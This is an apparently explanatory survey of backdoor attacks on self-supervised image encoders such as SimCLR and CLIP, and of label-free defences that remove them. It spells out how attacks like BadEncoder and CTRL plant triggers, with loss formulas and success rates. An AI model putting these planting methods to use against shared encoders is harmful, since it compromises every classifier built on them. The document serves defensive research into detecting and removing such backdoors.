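# Removing backdoors from self-supervised encoders without labelled images

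## Backdoored encoders and what a defender has to work with

An image encoder is a neural network that turns an image into a vector of numbers, called the image's features. Developers train small classifiers on these features, for example to recognise traffic signs. Such a classifier needs few labelled examples because the encoder has already learned to extract useful features. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in a network. The network behaves normally on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's chosen output when an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Classifiers built on a backdoored encoder (downstream classifiers) can inherit the backdoor, even when their own training data is clean.

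Suppose a team downloads an encoder from a public repository and has several thousand trusted but unlabelled photographs. The encoder works well on these photographs, but that doesn't rule out a backdoor, because backdoored encoders are designed to work well on clean images. The team does not know whether a trigger exists, what it would look like, or which class it would lead to. Training a replacement is usually too expensive. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained their encoder, CLIP, on 400 million image-text pairs. The team would therefore like to clean the weights it already has, but most methods for cleaning a trained network need labelled images, as Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*.

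### Training without labels

Self-supervised learning takes its training signal from the images themselves. Much of the research on backdoored encoders uses SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues introduced in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020).

SimCLR works through the data in batches of $N$ images. It alters each image twice at random, by cropping and resizing it, distorting its colours and blurring it, so that a batch yields $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns a view $\tilde{x}_i$ into features $h_i = f(\tilde{x}_i)$, and a small extra network $g$, the projection head, maps those features to a second vector $z_i = g(h_i)$. Two views of the same photograph form a positive pair. For a positive pair $(i,j)$ the loss is

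$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k=1}^{2N} \mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

Here $\mathrm{sim}(u,v) = u^\top v / (\|u\|\|v\|)$ is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ is a positive constant; the smaller it is, the more a given difference in similarity counts. The indicator $\mathbb{1}_{[k \neq i]}$ is 1 for every view except $i$, so the sum excludes the comparison of $i$ with itself. The numerator contains the similarity between view $i$ and its partner, and the denominator contains the same term plus the similarities to the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch. The loss therefore falls when $z_i$ moves towards its partner and away from the other views. Training minimises this loss over all positive pairs, in both orders, and afterwards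 the developer discards $g$ and keeps $f$.

The loss formula does not refer to classes, but Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that images of the same class end up close together in feature space. The loss favours whatever two altered views of an image have in common, such as the shape of a truck, which survives cropping and recolouring. A well-chosen trigger also survives these changes, so a backdoor can be introduced through the training data alone.

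CLIP replaces the second view with a caption. It trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on batches of $N$ image-caption pairs and computes the cosine similarity of every image with every caption. This gives $N$ similarities for true pairs and $N^2 - N$ for false ones. The loss is the average of two cross-entropies (the usual penalty for giving the right answer a low probability), one for picking the right caption for each image and the other for picking the right image for each caption. The trained model can classify images without further training. The user encodes a sentence such as "a photo of a truck" for each class and assigns a new image to the class whose sentence has the most similar encoding. Radford and colleagues list papers that describe training on captions with terms ranging from "unsupervised" to "supervised". Researchers who study backdoors count it as self-supervised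 because captions are not class labels.

### Accuracy and attack success

An encoder outputs features rather than class predictions, so researchers usually judge it with a linear probe. They freeze the encoder, train a single linear layer on its features with labelled images, and measure how often the layer's predictions are right. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, a probe on SimCLR features reached 76.5% accuracy, which Chen and colleagues reported as matching a ResNet-50 (a common image network) trained with labels throughout.

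Backdoor papers report two metrics for such a classifier. Clean accuracy (ACC) is its accuracy on test images without a trigger. Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images it assigns to the attacker's target class.

Suppose a test set holds 1,000 images, 100 in each of ten classes, and the attacker's target is "truck". The linear probe classifies 800 correctly, so ACC is 80%. When the experimenter pastes the trigger onto all 1,000 images, the probe labels 870 of them "truck", so ASR is 87%. A defence then reduces the 870 to 110, an ASR of 11%. If, say, 80 of those 110 images really are trucks, the 11% overstates what remains of the backdoor, because the probe mislabels only 30 of the 900 other images, or 3.3%.

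When the count includes images of the target class, the ASR should therefore be compared with the ASR that the same trigger gets on a clean encoder, not with zero. In *BadEncoder*, Jia, Liu and Gong (2021) report that this baseline was 10.38% for one ten-class dataset and 37.53% for another, SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers in which the target happened to be the most common digit.

Measuring ACC requires labels, and measuring ASR requires the trigger. The team that downloaded the encoder has neither, so it can run a defence but cannot check the result with the measures the papers report.

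### How the backdoor gets in

Attackers can backdoor an encoder in two ways, and *DEFUSE* (2026), a paper on defence, includes both in its threat model. In a training-manipulation attack, the attacker controls the training or alters a finished encoder. In a data-poisoning attack, the attacker only slips some images into the unlabelled training set.

BadEncoder is the standard example of manipulation. The attacker may be the provider of the encoder or a third party who takes a clean one, tampers with it and republishes it. Either way the attacker starts from a clean encoder $f$ and fine-tunes a copy $f'$. The ingredients are a trigger $e$, a set $D_s$ of unlabelled images, and at least one reference image $x_r$ of the target class, for instance a photograph of a truck from the web. With a single target and a single reference image, the attacker minimises $L_0 + \lambda_1 L_1 + \lambda_2 L_2$,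 where

$$L_0 = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_1 = -s\big(f'(x_r),\, f(x_r)\big)$$

$$L_2 = -\frac{1}{|D_s|}\sum_{x \in D_s} s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)$$

Here $s$ is cosine similarity, $x \oplus e$ is image $x$ with the trigger on it, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weights, both 1 by default. Minimising $L_0$ gives every triggered image the features of the reference truck. $L_1$ keeps the reference truck's features as they were in the clean encoder, so that a later classifier will still recognise it as a truck. $L_2$ does the same for the features of clean images, which hides the attack.

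Jia and colleagues tested the attack on an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and a downstream classifier for STL-10 (a similar set). The trigger was a white square in the corner of the image. The ASR was 99.73%, and ACC was 76.18%, against 76.14% for a classifier on the clean encoder. Without $L_1$, the ASR fell to 59.15%. Without $L_2$, ACC fell to 50.08% and the attack failed as well, because the classifier no longer recognised the reference truck. The attacker never accesses the victim's labelled data. The attack also worked on CLIP and on an encoder that Google had released.

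Poisoning gives the attacker far less control. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning* (2021), Saha, Tejankar and colleagues describe an attack known as SSL-Backdoor. They pasted a small square patch at random positions on half the images of one class in ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. This poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the data. They then trained encoders on the whole set in the normal way. They think the attack works because the patch looks almost the same in both views of an image, so the encoder easily learns to detect it, and because the patch appears only on images of the target class. One control fits this explanation. When the patch appeared in only one of the two views, the number of test images wrongly assigned to the target class dropped from 461 to 52.

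CTRL, by Li, Pang and colleagues (2022), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, also puts its trigger on unlabelled images of the target class, at most 1% of the data. The trigger is a faint change to certain frequencies across the whole image, which a random crop cannot cut away. Their account of the mechanism is a short calculation. Assume that the features of a triggered image are a mixture, $f(x \oplus e) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(e)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The loss pushes up the inner product of two views of that image. Writing $x^+$ and $e^+$ for the second view's image and trigger, that product is

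$$(1-\alpha)^2 f(x)^\top f(x^+) + \alpha^2 f(e)^\top f(e^+) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\big(f(x)^\top f(e^+) + f(e)^\top f(x^+)\big)$$

The first term is ordinary training, and the second teaches the encoder to recognise the trigger. The last term pulls the image and the trigger towards each other, and since every poisoned image shows a truck, the trigger drifts towards trucks. The mixture assumption holds only approximately in real encoders. Still, the calculation predicts a weak pull when the trigger is very faint or swamps the image, and the measured pull does rise and then fall as the trigger gets stronger.

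### Why the route matters to a defender

BadEncoder's $L_0$ makes the encoder map triggered images to nearly the same point. Feng and colleagues put the trigger on 1,024 random CIFAR-10 images and averaged the cosine similarity between their features, which was 0.29 on a clean encoder and 0.99 on the backdoored one. A defender can look for such a point without any labels.

A poisoning attack has no such term. The attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target class, so nothing in training forces the encoder to give a triggered ship and a triggered dog similar features. In *SSL-Cleanse*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2023) note that adding the trigger to images of other classes does not consistently produce similar features. They also note that the detector Feng and colleagues built on the collapse is right only about half the time on poisoned encoders, which is no better than chance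 for a yes-or-no question.

The strength of the backdoor also varies between poisoned encoders. Saha and colleagues repeated their attack with ten pairs of target class and trigger. For each pair, they added the trigger patch to 4,950 test images from other classes and counted the false positives, the patched images that were classified as the target.

| Training method | Average false positives | Lowest | Highest |
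|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 461 | 96 | 1,480 |
| BYOL | 1,442 | 289 | 3,682 |
| MSF | 830 | 14 | 2,520 |

All three methods pull views of one image together, as SimCLR does. The 14 mistakes are for MSF with Rottweiler as the target. A clean encoder made 15, so the attack did not work in that run. Averaging over runs like these can make a defence look better than it is, because some of the backdoors barely worked before the defence was applied.

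CTRL is stronger, with an ASR of 85.3% on CIFAR-10 under SimCLR, though only 20.4% on ImageNet-100. SSL-Backdoor reached 33.2% and 10.2% in the same comparison. An attack that leaves a faint trace can still do harm, because the attacker can poison with a weak trigger and use a strong one later. When Li and colleagues made the trigger five times as strong at test time as during poisoning, the ASR on CIFAR-10 rose from 36% to 99%. CTRL's triggered images are also hard to pick out because they sit among real images of the target class. A statistical detector caught 28% of them, compared with at least 63% when a similar frequency trigger was planted through labelled training.

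If the team could find labelled data, it could build a classifier on the encoder and scan that with tools made for classifiers, but this works badly. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a suspiciously small trigger for each class, detected a BadEncoder backdoor when the classifier's classes included the attacker's target, but missed it on two other datasets. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, Neural Cleanse missed the CTRL backdoor even on the dataset that included the target class.

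For any defence that has to find the trigger first, then, BadEncoder is the easier opponent, and success against it says little about CTRL.

### Where a defence can step in, and with what

Peng and colleagues sort backdoor defences by when they act. Training-time defences try to train a clean model on a poisoned dataset. For example, Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, train an encoder on the suspect data, use it to find the poisoned images, delete those and train again. In one case this raised accuracy on triggered images from 38.2% to 63.7%, compared with 64.6% for a clean model. The method requires the training set, so a team that downloaded only the weights cannot use it. Test-time defences leave the encoder as it is and screen the inputs. Post-purification defences change the weights after training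 to remove the backdoor while keeping the accuracy. They apply whether the backdoor came from poisoned data or from a tampered training run, so the team does not need to know which one happened.

A label-free defence of this last kind uses clean images without class labels. (It is unrelated to "clean-label" attacks, in which the attacker poisons labelled images but leaves the labels correct.) The defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the number of classes in the images, and has no clean copy of the encoder. The defender does have the encoder's weights, the images, and usually some knowledge of how the provider trained the encoder.

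The weights are the most dependable of these resources. With them, the defender can run the encoder on any input, compute gradients through it, and change or rearrange its parameters.

The images need no labels, but they must meet other conditions. Peng and colleagues assume a small fraction of clean samples from the training data. Zheng and colleagues also ask for a small unlabelled set, but allow it to differ from the data that trained the encoder, which is closer to the team's position. In both cases someone has to vouch that the images are clean. Saha and colleagues describe an attacker who posts poisoned images on the web for collection scripts to pick up, and a defender who scrapes the same sites may collect them too.

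The papers disagree about whether a defender can be expected to know the training method. To use the defence by Peng and colleagues, a defender must be able to retrain the model with its original procedure, which for a SimCLR encoder means the contrastive loss and its augmentations. In *The Platonic Defense*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) object that people who use an encoder typically have no access to the pre-training data or the procedure. For a well-documented encoder, the objection seems too strong about the procedure, since a published paper will often name the loss and the augmentations. The objection is stronger for an anonymous upload, where a defender has only the uploader's account of how the encoder was trained.

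## Why adversarial training methods use labels

Suppose the team had downloaded a finished classifier instead of an encoder, and had labels for its clean images. It could then use adversarial training, which alternates between searching for the change to the input that most increases the model's error and training the model to classify the input correctly despite that change. Researchers developed this method to defend against adversarial examples, which are inputs with small alterations that make a network misclassify them. Networks without a backdoor have adversarial examples too, but a trigger is also a change to the input that causes a wrong answer. A thorough search should therefore find the trigger, or something that works like it, even though the defender doesn't know what the trigger looks like.

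### One perturbation for many images

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, wrote this idea down as a min-max problem. The defender has a suspect classifier $F_\theta$ with weights $\theta$, and $n$ clean images $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$. The repaired weights are

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} H(\delta, \theta), \qquad H(\delta,\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(F_\theta(x_i + \delta),\, y_i\big)$$

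Here $\delta$ is a perturbation, an image-sized array of pixel changes, and $C$ limits how large those changes can be. The loss $L$ is high when the classifier gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximisation finds the single $\delta$ that increases the loss most when added to all $n$ images. The outer minimisation changes the weights to keep the loss low even when this $\delta$ is added.

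In ordinary adversarial training, each image gets its own perturbation. Here all the images share one, because the attacker is assumed to put the same trigger on every image. Sharing also helps when clean images are scarce. For linear classifiers, Zeng and colleagues prove a bound on the error on new images, with a term that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of clean images. A comparable bound for separate perturbations has an extra factor of $\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of input dimensions, which is in the thousands for images.

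Zeng and colleagues tested the obvious approach to the problem, which alternates between an existing algorithm for shared perturbations and ordinary weight updates. In 20 runs on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate fell slowly and erratically, and varied widely between runs. They give two reasons. First, the existing algorithm computes a perturbation for each image and adds them up, so the perturbations can cancel out. Second, the weight update treats $\delta$ as fixed, which is justified if the search has found the true maximum and the loss is convex, but neither is true for a neural network.

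Their own algorithm, I-BAU (Implicit Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning), repeats the following steps:

1. Start from $\delta = 0$ and take several gradient steps that raise $H$, with the weights held fixed. Call the result $\delta(\theta)$, since it depends on the weights.
2. Compute how the loss $\psi(\theta) = H(\delta(\theta), \theta)$ changes with the weights, allowing for the fact that different weights would have led the search to a different $\delta$.
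3. Move the weights a step in the direction that lowers $\psi$.

The gradient in step 2 has two parts:

$$\nabla \psi(\theta) = \nabla_2 H(\delta(\theta),\theta) + \big(\nabla\delta(\theta)\big)^{\top}\, \nabla_1 H(\delta(\theta),\theta)$$

The symbols $\nabla_1$ and $\nabla_2$ stand for derivatives with respect to the perturbation and the weights. The first part is the ordinary gradient, which treats $\delta$ as fixed. The second part accounts for the shift in $\delta$. It contains $\nabla\delta(\theta)$, the rate at which the perturbation moves as the weights move. Differentiating through every step of the search would use a lot of memory, so Zeng and colleagues take a formula from the implicit function theorem:

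$$\nabla\delta(\theta) = -\big(\nabla_1^2 H\big)^{-1}\, \nabla_{1,2}^2 H$$

This formula depends only on the end point of the search, and an iterative solver can approximate the formula in a few rounds. The resulting gradient is the implicit hypergradient named in the paper's title.

The formula is exact only where $\nabla_1 H = 0$, and at such a point the second part of the gradient is zero anyway. The correction therefore matters only when the search has stopped short of that point, where the formula is inexact. Zeng and colleagues defend the approximation by analogy with other optimisation methods that tolerate inaccurate second derivatives. The experiments support it better, because with the hypergradient the ASR fell quickly and smoothly, and one weight update was often enough.

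With 5,000 labelled clean images from CIFAR-10, I-BAU reduced the ASRs of seven single-target attacks from above 98% to between 3.4% and 18.3%, while ACC fell by 1.3 to 2.5 points. An ASR of about 10%, the rate of random guessing, counted as a success. I-BAU took 7 seconds on average to bring the ASR below 20%, compared with 385 seconds for the class-by-class search of Neural Cleanse. With only 100 labelled images, I-BAU cut the ASR of one attack from 99.96% to 4.00%, while ACC fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. Neural Cleanse left the ASR at 99.92% with the same images. I-BAU also reduced the ASR of WaNet, which warps the image instead of adding a pattern to it, from 99.62% to 10.80%. The theory does not predict this result, because the min-max objective covers only added patterns.

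The case for labelled removal is strong. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or the target class, or have access to the training data, and may need no more than 100 labels, which one person could write in an afternoon.

### Perturbing neurons and comparing models

In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) perturb the network's neurons instead of its inputs. Their method, ANP, multiplies the weights of neuron $k$ by $1 + \delta_k$ and its bias by $1 + \xi_k$, where every $\delta_k$ and $\xi_k$ lies between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$. It searches for the values that most increase the classification loss on clean images. Wu and Wang found that backdoored networks make more errors than a clean network under the same limit $\epsilon$. In most of these errors, the backdoored networks misclassify the image as the attacker's target class, even though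 no image contains the trigger. Wu and Wang attribute this to the neurons behind the backdoor, which are almost inactive on clean images but activate when scaled up.

ANP then learns a mask $m_k$ between 0 and 1 for each neuron by minimising

$$\alpha\, \mathcal{L}(m \odot w,\, b) + (1-\alpha) \max_{\delta,\, \xi \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n} \mathcal{L}\big((m+\delta)\odot w,\, (1+\xi)\odot b\big)$$

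Here $w$ and $b$ are the weights and biases, $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's parameters by that neuron's factor, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the average classification loss on the labelled clean images. The first term keeps the pruned classifier accurate. The second lowers the masks of neurons that raise the loss when perturbed, and ANP removes neurons whose final mask is below a threshold. A ResNet-18 has 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so ANP has few values to learn and a small dataset is enough. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, ANP brought the ASR below 1% for five of six attacks and lowered ACC by 1.47 points on average.

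More search steps can make ANP less effective. Against a trigger blended into the whole image, with $\epsilon = 0.4$, the ASR was 0.46% after one search step and 31.34% after ten. Wu and Wang explain that when $\epsilon$ is large, a longer search makes many harmless neurons look suspicious, so ANP can no longer distinguish them from the backdoor neurons.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2023) object in *Shared Adversarial Unlearning* that I-BAU assumes one trigger for all images, while some attackers generate a different trigger for each. Their method, SAU, returns to a separate perturbation per image. Most of the adversarial examples it finds may be unrelated to the backdoor, and training against all of them lowers accuracy.

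SAU narrows the search by comparing the suspect classifier $F_{\mathrm{bd}}$ with the copy $F_\theta$ under repair. Suppose a trigger makes the suspect classifier label a ship as "truck". If the trigger still works on the copy, the copy also answers "truck". Any surviving trigger that worked on the suspect classifier therefore produces the same wrong answer from both models, which Wei and colleagues call a shared adversarial example:

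$$F_{\mathrm{bd}}(\tilde{x}) = F_\theta(\tilde{x}) \neq y$$

where $\tilde{x}$ is the perturbed image and $y$ its correct label. If only the copy is wrong, or if the two models give different wrong answers, $\tilde{x}$ isn't an example of that surviving backdoor. SAU looks for shared examples and trains the copy until it either gives the correct label or at least disagrees with the suspect classifier. Wei and colleagues also prove that the backdoor's success rate cannot exceed the rate at which the worst perturbations succeed, provided that the trigger is among the perturbations the search allows.

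### How much the labelled methods remove

Peng and colleagues tested all three methods on backdoored classifiers, giving each defence 5% of the clean training data, with labels. The table below shows results for four attacks on ImageNet100 that each poisoned 0.5% of the data. Each cell gives ACC, then ASR, in percent.

| Attack | No defence | ANP | I-BAU | SAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet (small patch) | 84.30 / 99.78 | 78.44 / 94.18 | 73.70 / 8.34 | 73.86 / 0.28 |
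| Blended (faint overlay) | 84.44 / 94.32 | 84.56 / 93.27 | 74.22 / 62.34 | 73.84 / 3.72 |
| LF (smooth pattern) | 84.24 / 98.87 | 81.32 / 86.20 | 74.36 / 74.97 | 75.22 / 0.18 |
| SSBA (a different trigger per image) | 84.30 / 95.31 | 76.96 / 6.18 | 71.52 / 1.19 | 76.12 / 0.89 |

Using labels does not guarantee that a defence removes the backdoor. Peng and colleagues count a defence as successful if it brings the ASR below 15%. In their main results on ImageNet100, the ASR started above that threshold in 15 settings. ANP succeeded in one of them, I-BAU in five and SAU in 14, but SAU also lowered ACC by 8 to 17 points in most settings. The older Neural Cleanse balanced ASR and ACC better on the BadNet patch, with an ASR of 0.52% and an ACC of 81.92%, but it left the ASR of the Blended attack at 94.32%.

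The results for I-BAU do not fit Wei and colleagues' objection. I-BAU removed SSBA, whose triggers differ from image to image, but failed on Blended, which uses the same overlay on every image. The size limit $C$ may partly explain this. In an experiment on traffic signs, Zeng and colleagues found that I-BAU worked well when $C$ was larger than the trigger's norm. A pattern that covers a large photograph has a large norm even if it is faint.

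ANP's failure is harder to reconcile with Wu and Wang's figures. Peng and colleagues themselves found ANP effective against several attacks on CIFAR-10, including BadNet, where it left an ASR of 0.02% at 5% poisoning. Its settings may transfer badly to larger images and networks. Wu and Wang had to halve $\epsilon$ for one small architecture because the optimisation failed to converge. Peng and colleagues were also comparing these methods with their own, and researchers usually have less reason to tune a competitor's method carefully. Even when ASR is low after a defence, attackers can often reactivate backdoors that ANP and SAU appeared to remove, as Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*.

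### What the labels are for

Newer methods still rely on labels. The basic version of BI-BAU, the defence that Zhu and colleagues propose, also assumes a small set of clean, labelled images. These methods use labels for three purposes, and for each purpose an encoder lacks something different.

The inner search in adversarial training looks for a perturbation that maximises a loss. Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a ship a 90% probability of being a ship. The cross-entropy loss $H$ is then $-\ln 0.9 \approx 0.11$. If a perturbation lowers that probability to 1%, the loss rises to $-\ln 0.01 \approx 4.6$. The search follows the gradient of this loss with respect to the pixels. An encoder returns perhaps 512 numbers for the same photograph, and none of them is the probability of "ship", so $H$ is undefined even if the photograph is labelled.

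The same gap affects the other two methods. ANP identifies sensitive neurons by how much they raise the classification loss. SAU checks whether two models give the same answer and whether that answer is wrong, but two encoders almost never produce exactly the same features, and features aren't right or wrong. A defender could instead look for perturbations that move the features far, but this counts every large movement as damage, even one that would not change the answer of any classifier the defender intends to build.

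Labels give the weight update a correct answer to aim for. Zeng and colleagues state the defender's goal as $F(x+\delta) = F(x)$, which contains no label. An encoder could satisfy this equation by giving every image the same features, but then it would be useless, even though no trigger would work on it. Labels rule this out for a classifier, because with ten equally common classes, a classifier that gives every image the same answer is wrong about 90% of the time.

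Labels also come from outside the suspect network, so training on them can correct its mistakes. When Zeng and colleagues applied I-BAU to a BadNets backdoor in a traffic-sign classifier, ACC rose from 97.69% to 99.38%, which they attributed to the 5,000 clean images. For an encoder, the most obvious training target for a perturbed image is the encoder's own features for the clean version. But those features come from the suspect network and change whenever its weights change. Storing the original features would keep the target fixed, but it would also preserve any errors in them.

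Defenders use labels to check accuracy and decide when to stop. Removing a backdoor usually lowers accuracy somewhat, and more rounds can lower it further. Zeng and colleagues reported their CIFAR-10 results for I-BAU at the point where its accuracy had fallen to about the level of the best competing method. Fine-pruning, another method in their comparison, removes neurons until accuracy on 1,000 labelled images drops to a set level. Without labels, a defender cannot find either stopping point.

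A defence can badly damage a model's accuracy while removing a backdoor, and a defender without labels may not notice. When Peng and colleagues applied SAU to a CIFAR-10 classifier with a BadNet backdoor at 1% poisoning, the ASR fell to 2.06%, but ACC fell from 93.14% to 65.38%. A few hundred labelled images would be enough for a defender to notice that drop in accuracy and discard the result. Without labels, someone defending an encoder could track its self-supervised loss on clean images, but that is only an indirect guide to how well a future classifier will do.

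Labels do not help the defender measure ASR, but the defender can use the highest loss that the inner search reaches as a partial substitute. If the search is good enough to find the worst case, and no perturbation within the size limit raises the loss much, then no trigger within that limit works on those images. For ANP's settings, Wu and Wang suggest that the defender tune them against a known backdoor. The value $\alpha = 0.2$, chosen on BadNets, also worked against Blend. To do the same with an encoder, the team would have to plant a backdoor in one and then train a classifier on it with labelled images to see whether the backdoor had gone.

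### Borrowed labels and labelled probes

A defender who has a classifier but no labels can use the classifier's predictions on clean images as pseudo-labels. These are mostly correct even if the classifier has a backdoor. For the ImageNet100 classifier with the BadNet backdoor, about five in six would be correct, which is probably good enough for the inner search and tolerable for the weight update. Pseudo-labels are less useful for checking accuracy. They are the suspect model's own predictions, so agreement starts at 100% and measures only how far the repaired model has drifted from the suspect one.

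A bare encoder does not predict classes, so the team cannot use its predictions as labels. The team could group images with similar features and use the groups as classes, but it would first need to know how many groups to make. Zheng and colleagues report that a standard method for choosing this number gave only 20 groups for ImageNet-100, which has 100 classes. CLIP is a partial exception, because its text encoder can turn a list of class names into a classifier. The team still has to choose the names and trust the text encoder.

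The other option is to use labelled images to train a probe on the encoder. Every term in the min-max objective is then defined for the combined classifier, but the probe's classes may have little to do with the backdoor.

Zheng and colleagues poisoned an encoder's CIFAR-10 training data with "airplane" as the target class, then trained probes on CIFAR-10, STL-10, and the traffic-sign dataset GTSRB. They scanned the resulting classifiers with Neural Cleanse (NC) and ABS. NC computes an anomaly index, which is high when one class needs an unusually small trigger, and reports a backdoor when the index exceeds 2.0. ABS stimulates individual neurons to find those that push the classifier towards one class, builds a trigger from them, and reports a backdoor when the trigger's success rate exceeds 0.88.

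| Attack on the encoder | Probe trained on | NC index | ABS success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor | CIFAR-10 | 2.05 | 0.89 |
| SSL-Backdoor | STL-10 | 1.42 | 0.34 |
| SSL-Backdoor | GTSRB | 1.68 | 0.29 |
| CTRL | CIFAR-10 | 1.52 | 0.52 |
| CTRL | STL-10 | 1.28 | 0.44 |
| CTRL | GTSRB | 1.16 | 0.37 |

The scanners detected SSL-Backdoor only when the probe used the same dataset as the encoder, and even then only barely. They missed CTRL in all three cases. Zheng and colleagues attribute the misses on STL-10 and GTSRB to classes that overlap only partly, or not at all, with CIFAR-10's. That can't be the whole explanation, because STL-10, like CIFAR-10, has an airplane class.

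These are tests of detection, but a repair method such as I-BAU doesn't need to decide first whether a classifier has a backdoor. But any search that works through a probe has the same limitation. A linear probe computes its class scores as $Wf(x) + c$, where $W$ has one row per class and $c$ is a constant vector. If a trigger changes the features by some vector $v$ with $Wv = 0$, the scores stay the same and the search gets no signal. With 512 features and ten classes, these vectors form a subspace of at least 502 dimensions. A real trigger is unlikely to change the features only within that subspace, so it will usually change the scores. However, a trigger that moves features strongly towards "airplane" may barely change the scores of a traffic-sign classifier.

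How much the need for labels matters depends on how the team will use the encoder. If the team will build only a traffic-sign classifier and has labelled traffic signs, it can run I-BAU on the complete classifier and ignore any backdoor that never affects traffic signs. If the team wants to use the encoder for several tasks or share it with others, it would need labels for classes that nobody has chosen yet.

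## Adversarial training without labels

Zeng and colleagues' goal for a repaired classifier, $F(x+\delta) = F(x)$, compares the model's output on a perturbed image with its output on the original. An encoder has outputs too, so a defender can keep the min-max scheme and replace each label with a target in feature space. For an encoder $f_\theta$ and $n$ clean, unlabelled images $x_i$, the problem becomes

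$$\min_\theta \max_{\|\delta\| \le C} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d\big(f_\theta(x_i+\delta),\, t_i\big), \qquad d(u,v) = 1 - \mathrm{sim}(u,v)$$

The target $t_i$ is the feature vector of the clean image $x_i$. The distance $d$ is 0 when two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The inner step searches for the perturbation that moves the features furthest from their targets, and the outer step changes the weights to move them back.

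The defender computes the target features once, with the suspect encoder before repair, and stores them. If the targets came from the encoder under repair, it could still bring the loss to zero by giving every image the same features. The stored features are usually good. BadEncoder's $L_2$ term, for example, preserves the features of clean images to hide the backdoor, which also makes them usable as targets.

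The defender also has to start the search from a small random perturbation. I-BAU starts from $\delta = 0$, but here the distance is at its minimum when $\delta = 0$, so the gradient is zero and the search would never move.

A contrastive loss avoids both problems. The perturbed image and its original form the positive pair, and the other images in a batch of $N$ serve as the comparison:

$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), f_\theta(x_i))/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\mathrm{sim}(f_\theta(x_i+\delta), f_\theta(x_k))/\tau\big)}$$

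The inner step can now raise the loss by moving the perturbed image away from its original or towards other images. The outer step does the reverse. An encoder that gives every image the same features has a loss of $\log N$, which is far from the minimum, so training doesn't favour that solution.

Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2023) use a contrastive loss in this way in *Rethinking the Necessity of Labels in Backdoor Removal*. Their method, Contrastive Backdoor Defense (CBD), searches for backdoors in feature space and then fine-tunes the encoder on the adversarial examples it finds. They report that these examples mimic images with the real trigger. They call this surprising, and it is, because nothing in the loss refers to the attacker's target. The backdoor probably gives the search a shortcut by letting a small change in the pixels cause a large change in the features. Similarly, Wu and Wang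 had found that when they perturbed neurons, most of the resulting errors went to the target class.

Xiong and colleagues tested CBD on backdoored encoders from both supervised and self-supervised training, and claim results comparable to or better than those of defences that use labels. The strength of this claim depends on which labelled defences they compared CBD with, because such defences vary widely in effectiveness, as ANP and SAU did in the tests by Peng and colleagues. A method could match a weak labelled defence and still leave most backdoors in place.

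*SSL-ABD* (Yang et al., 2024) also starts from a min-max problem, for a defender with only a limited amount of training data. The method first simulates the trigger pattern adversarially, then removes the backdoor through feature distillation, which trains one network to reproduce another's features. If the suspect encoder provides those features from clean images while the network under repair receives perturbed ones, this is the version with stored targets. Yang et al. report removing backdoors planted by CTRL and SSL-Backdoor. SSL-Backdoor is the easier test because the attack is often weak to begin with.

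### Whether the search finds the trigger

Zheng and colleagues object that the defender in SSL-ABD does not know the target class, which makes it hard to simulate the trigger and therefore to remove the backdoor. To see when this matters, suppose the encoder gives a ship the features $(1, 0)$, and one perturbation within the size limit moves them to $(0, 1)$ without changing the answer of any classifier the team will build. This harmless shift has a cosine distance of $1 - 0 = 1.0$ from the clean features.

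If a trigger moves the ship's features to $(-0.6, 0.8)$, the distance is $1 - (-0.6) = 1.6$, and the search selects the trigger over the harmless shift without any information about the target class. If the trigger instead moves the features to $(0.8, 0.6)$, the distance is only $1 - 0.8 = 0.2$, and the search selects the harmless shift. The backdoor can still work in this second case. For example, a linear classifier might label an image "truck" whenever $0.8a + 0.6b$ exceeds 0.9, where $(a, b)$ are the image's features. The clean ship then scores 0.8, the shifted ship 0.6 and the triggered ship 1.0, so the classifier labels only the triggered ship a truck.

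The objection therefore holds for backdoors that move features a short way, but not for those that move them further than any other perturbation within the limit. BadEncoder probably lies between the two. Feng and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.29 on a clean encoder, so an attack that moves one random image's features onto another's should produce a distance of about 0.7. Whether the search finds the backdoor depends on how far harmless perturbations can move the features.

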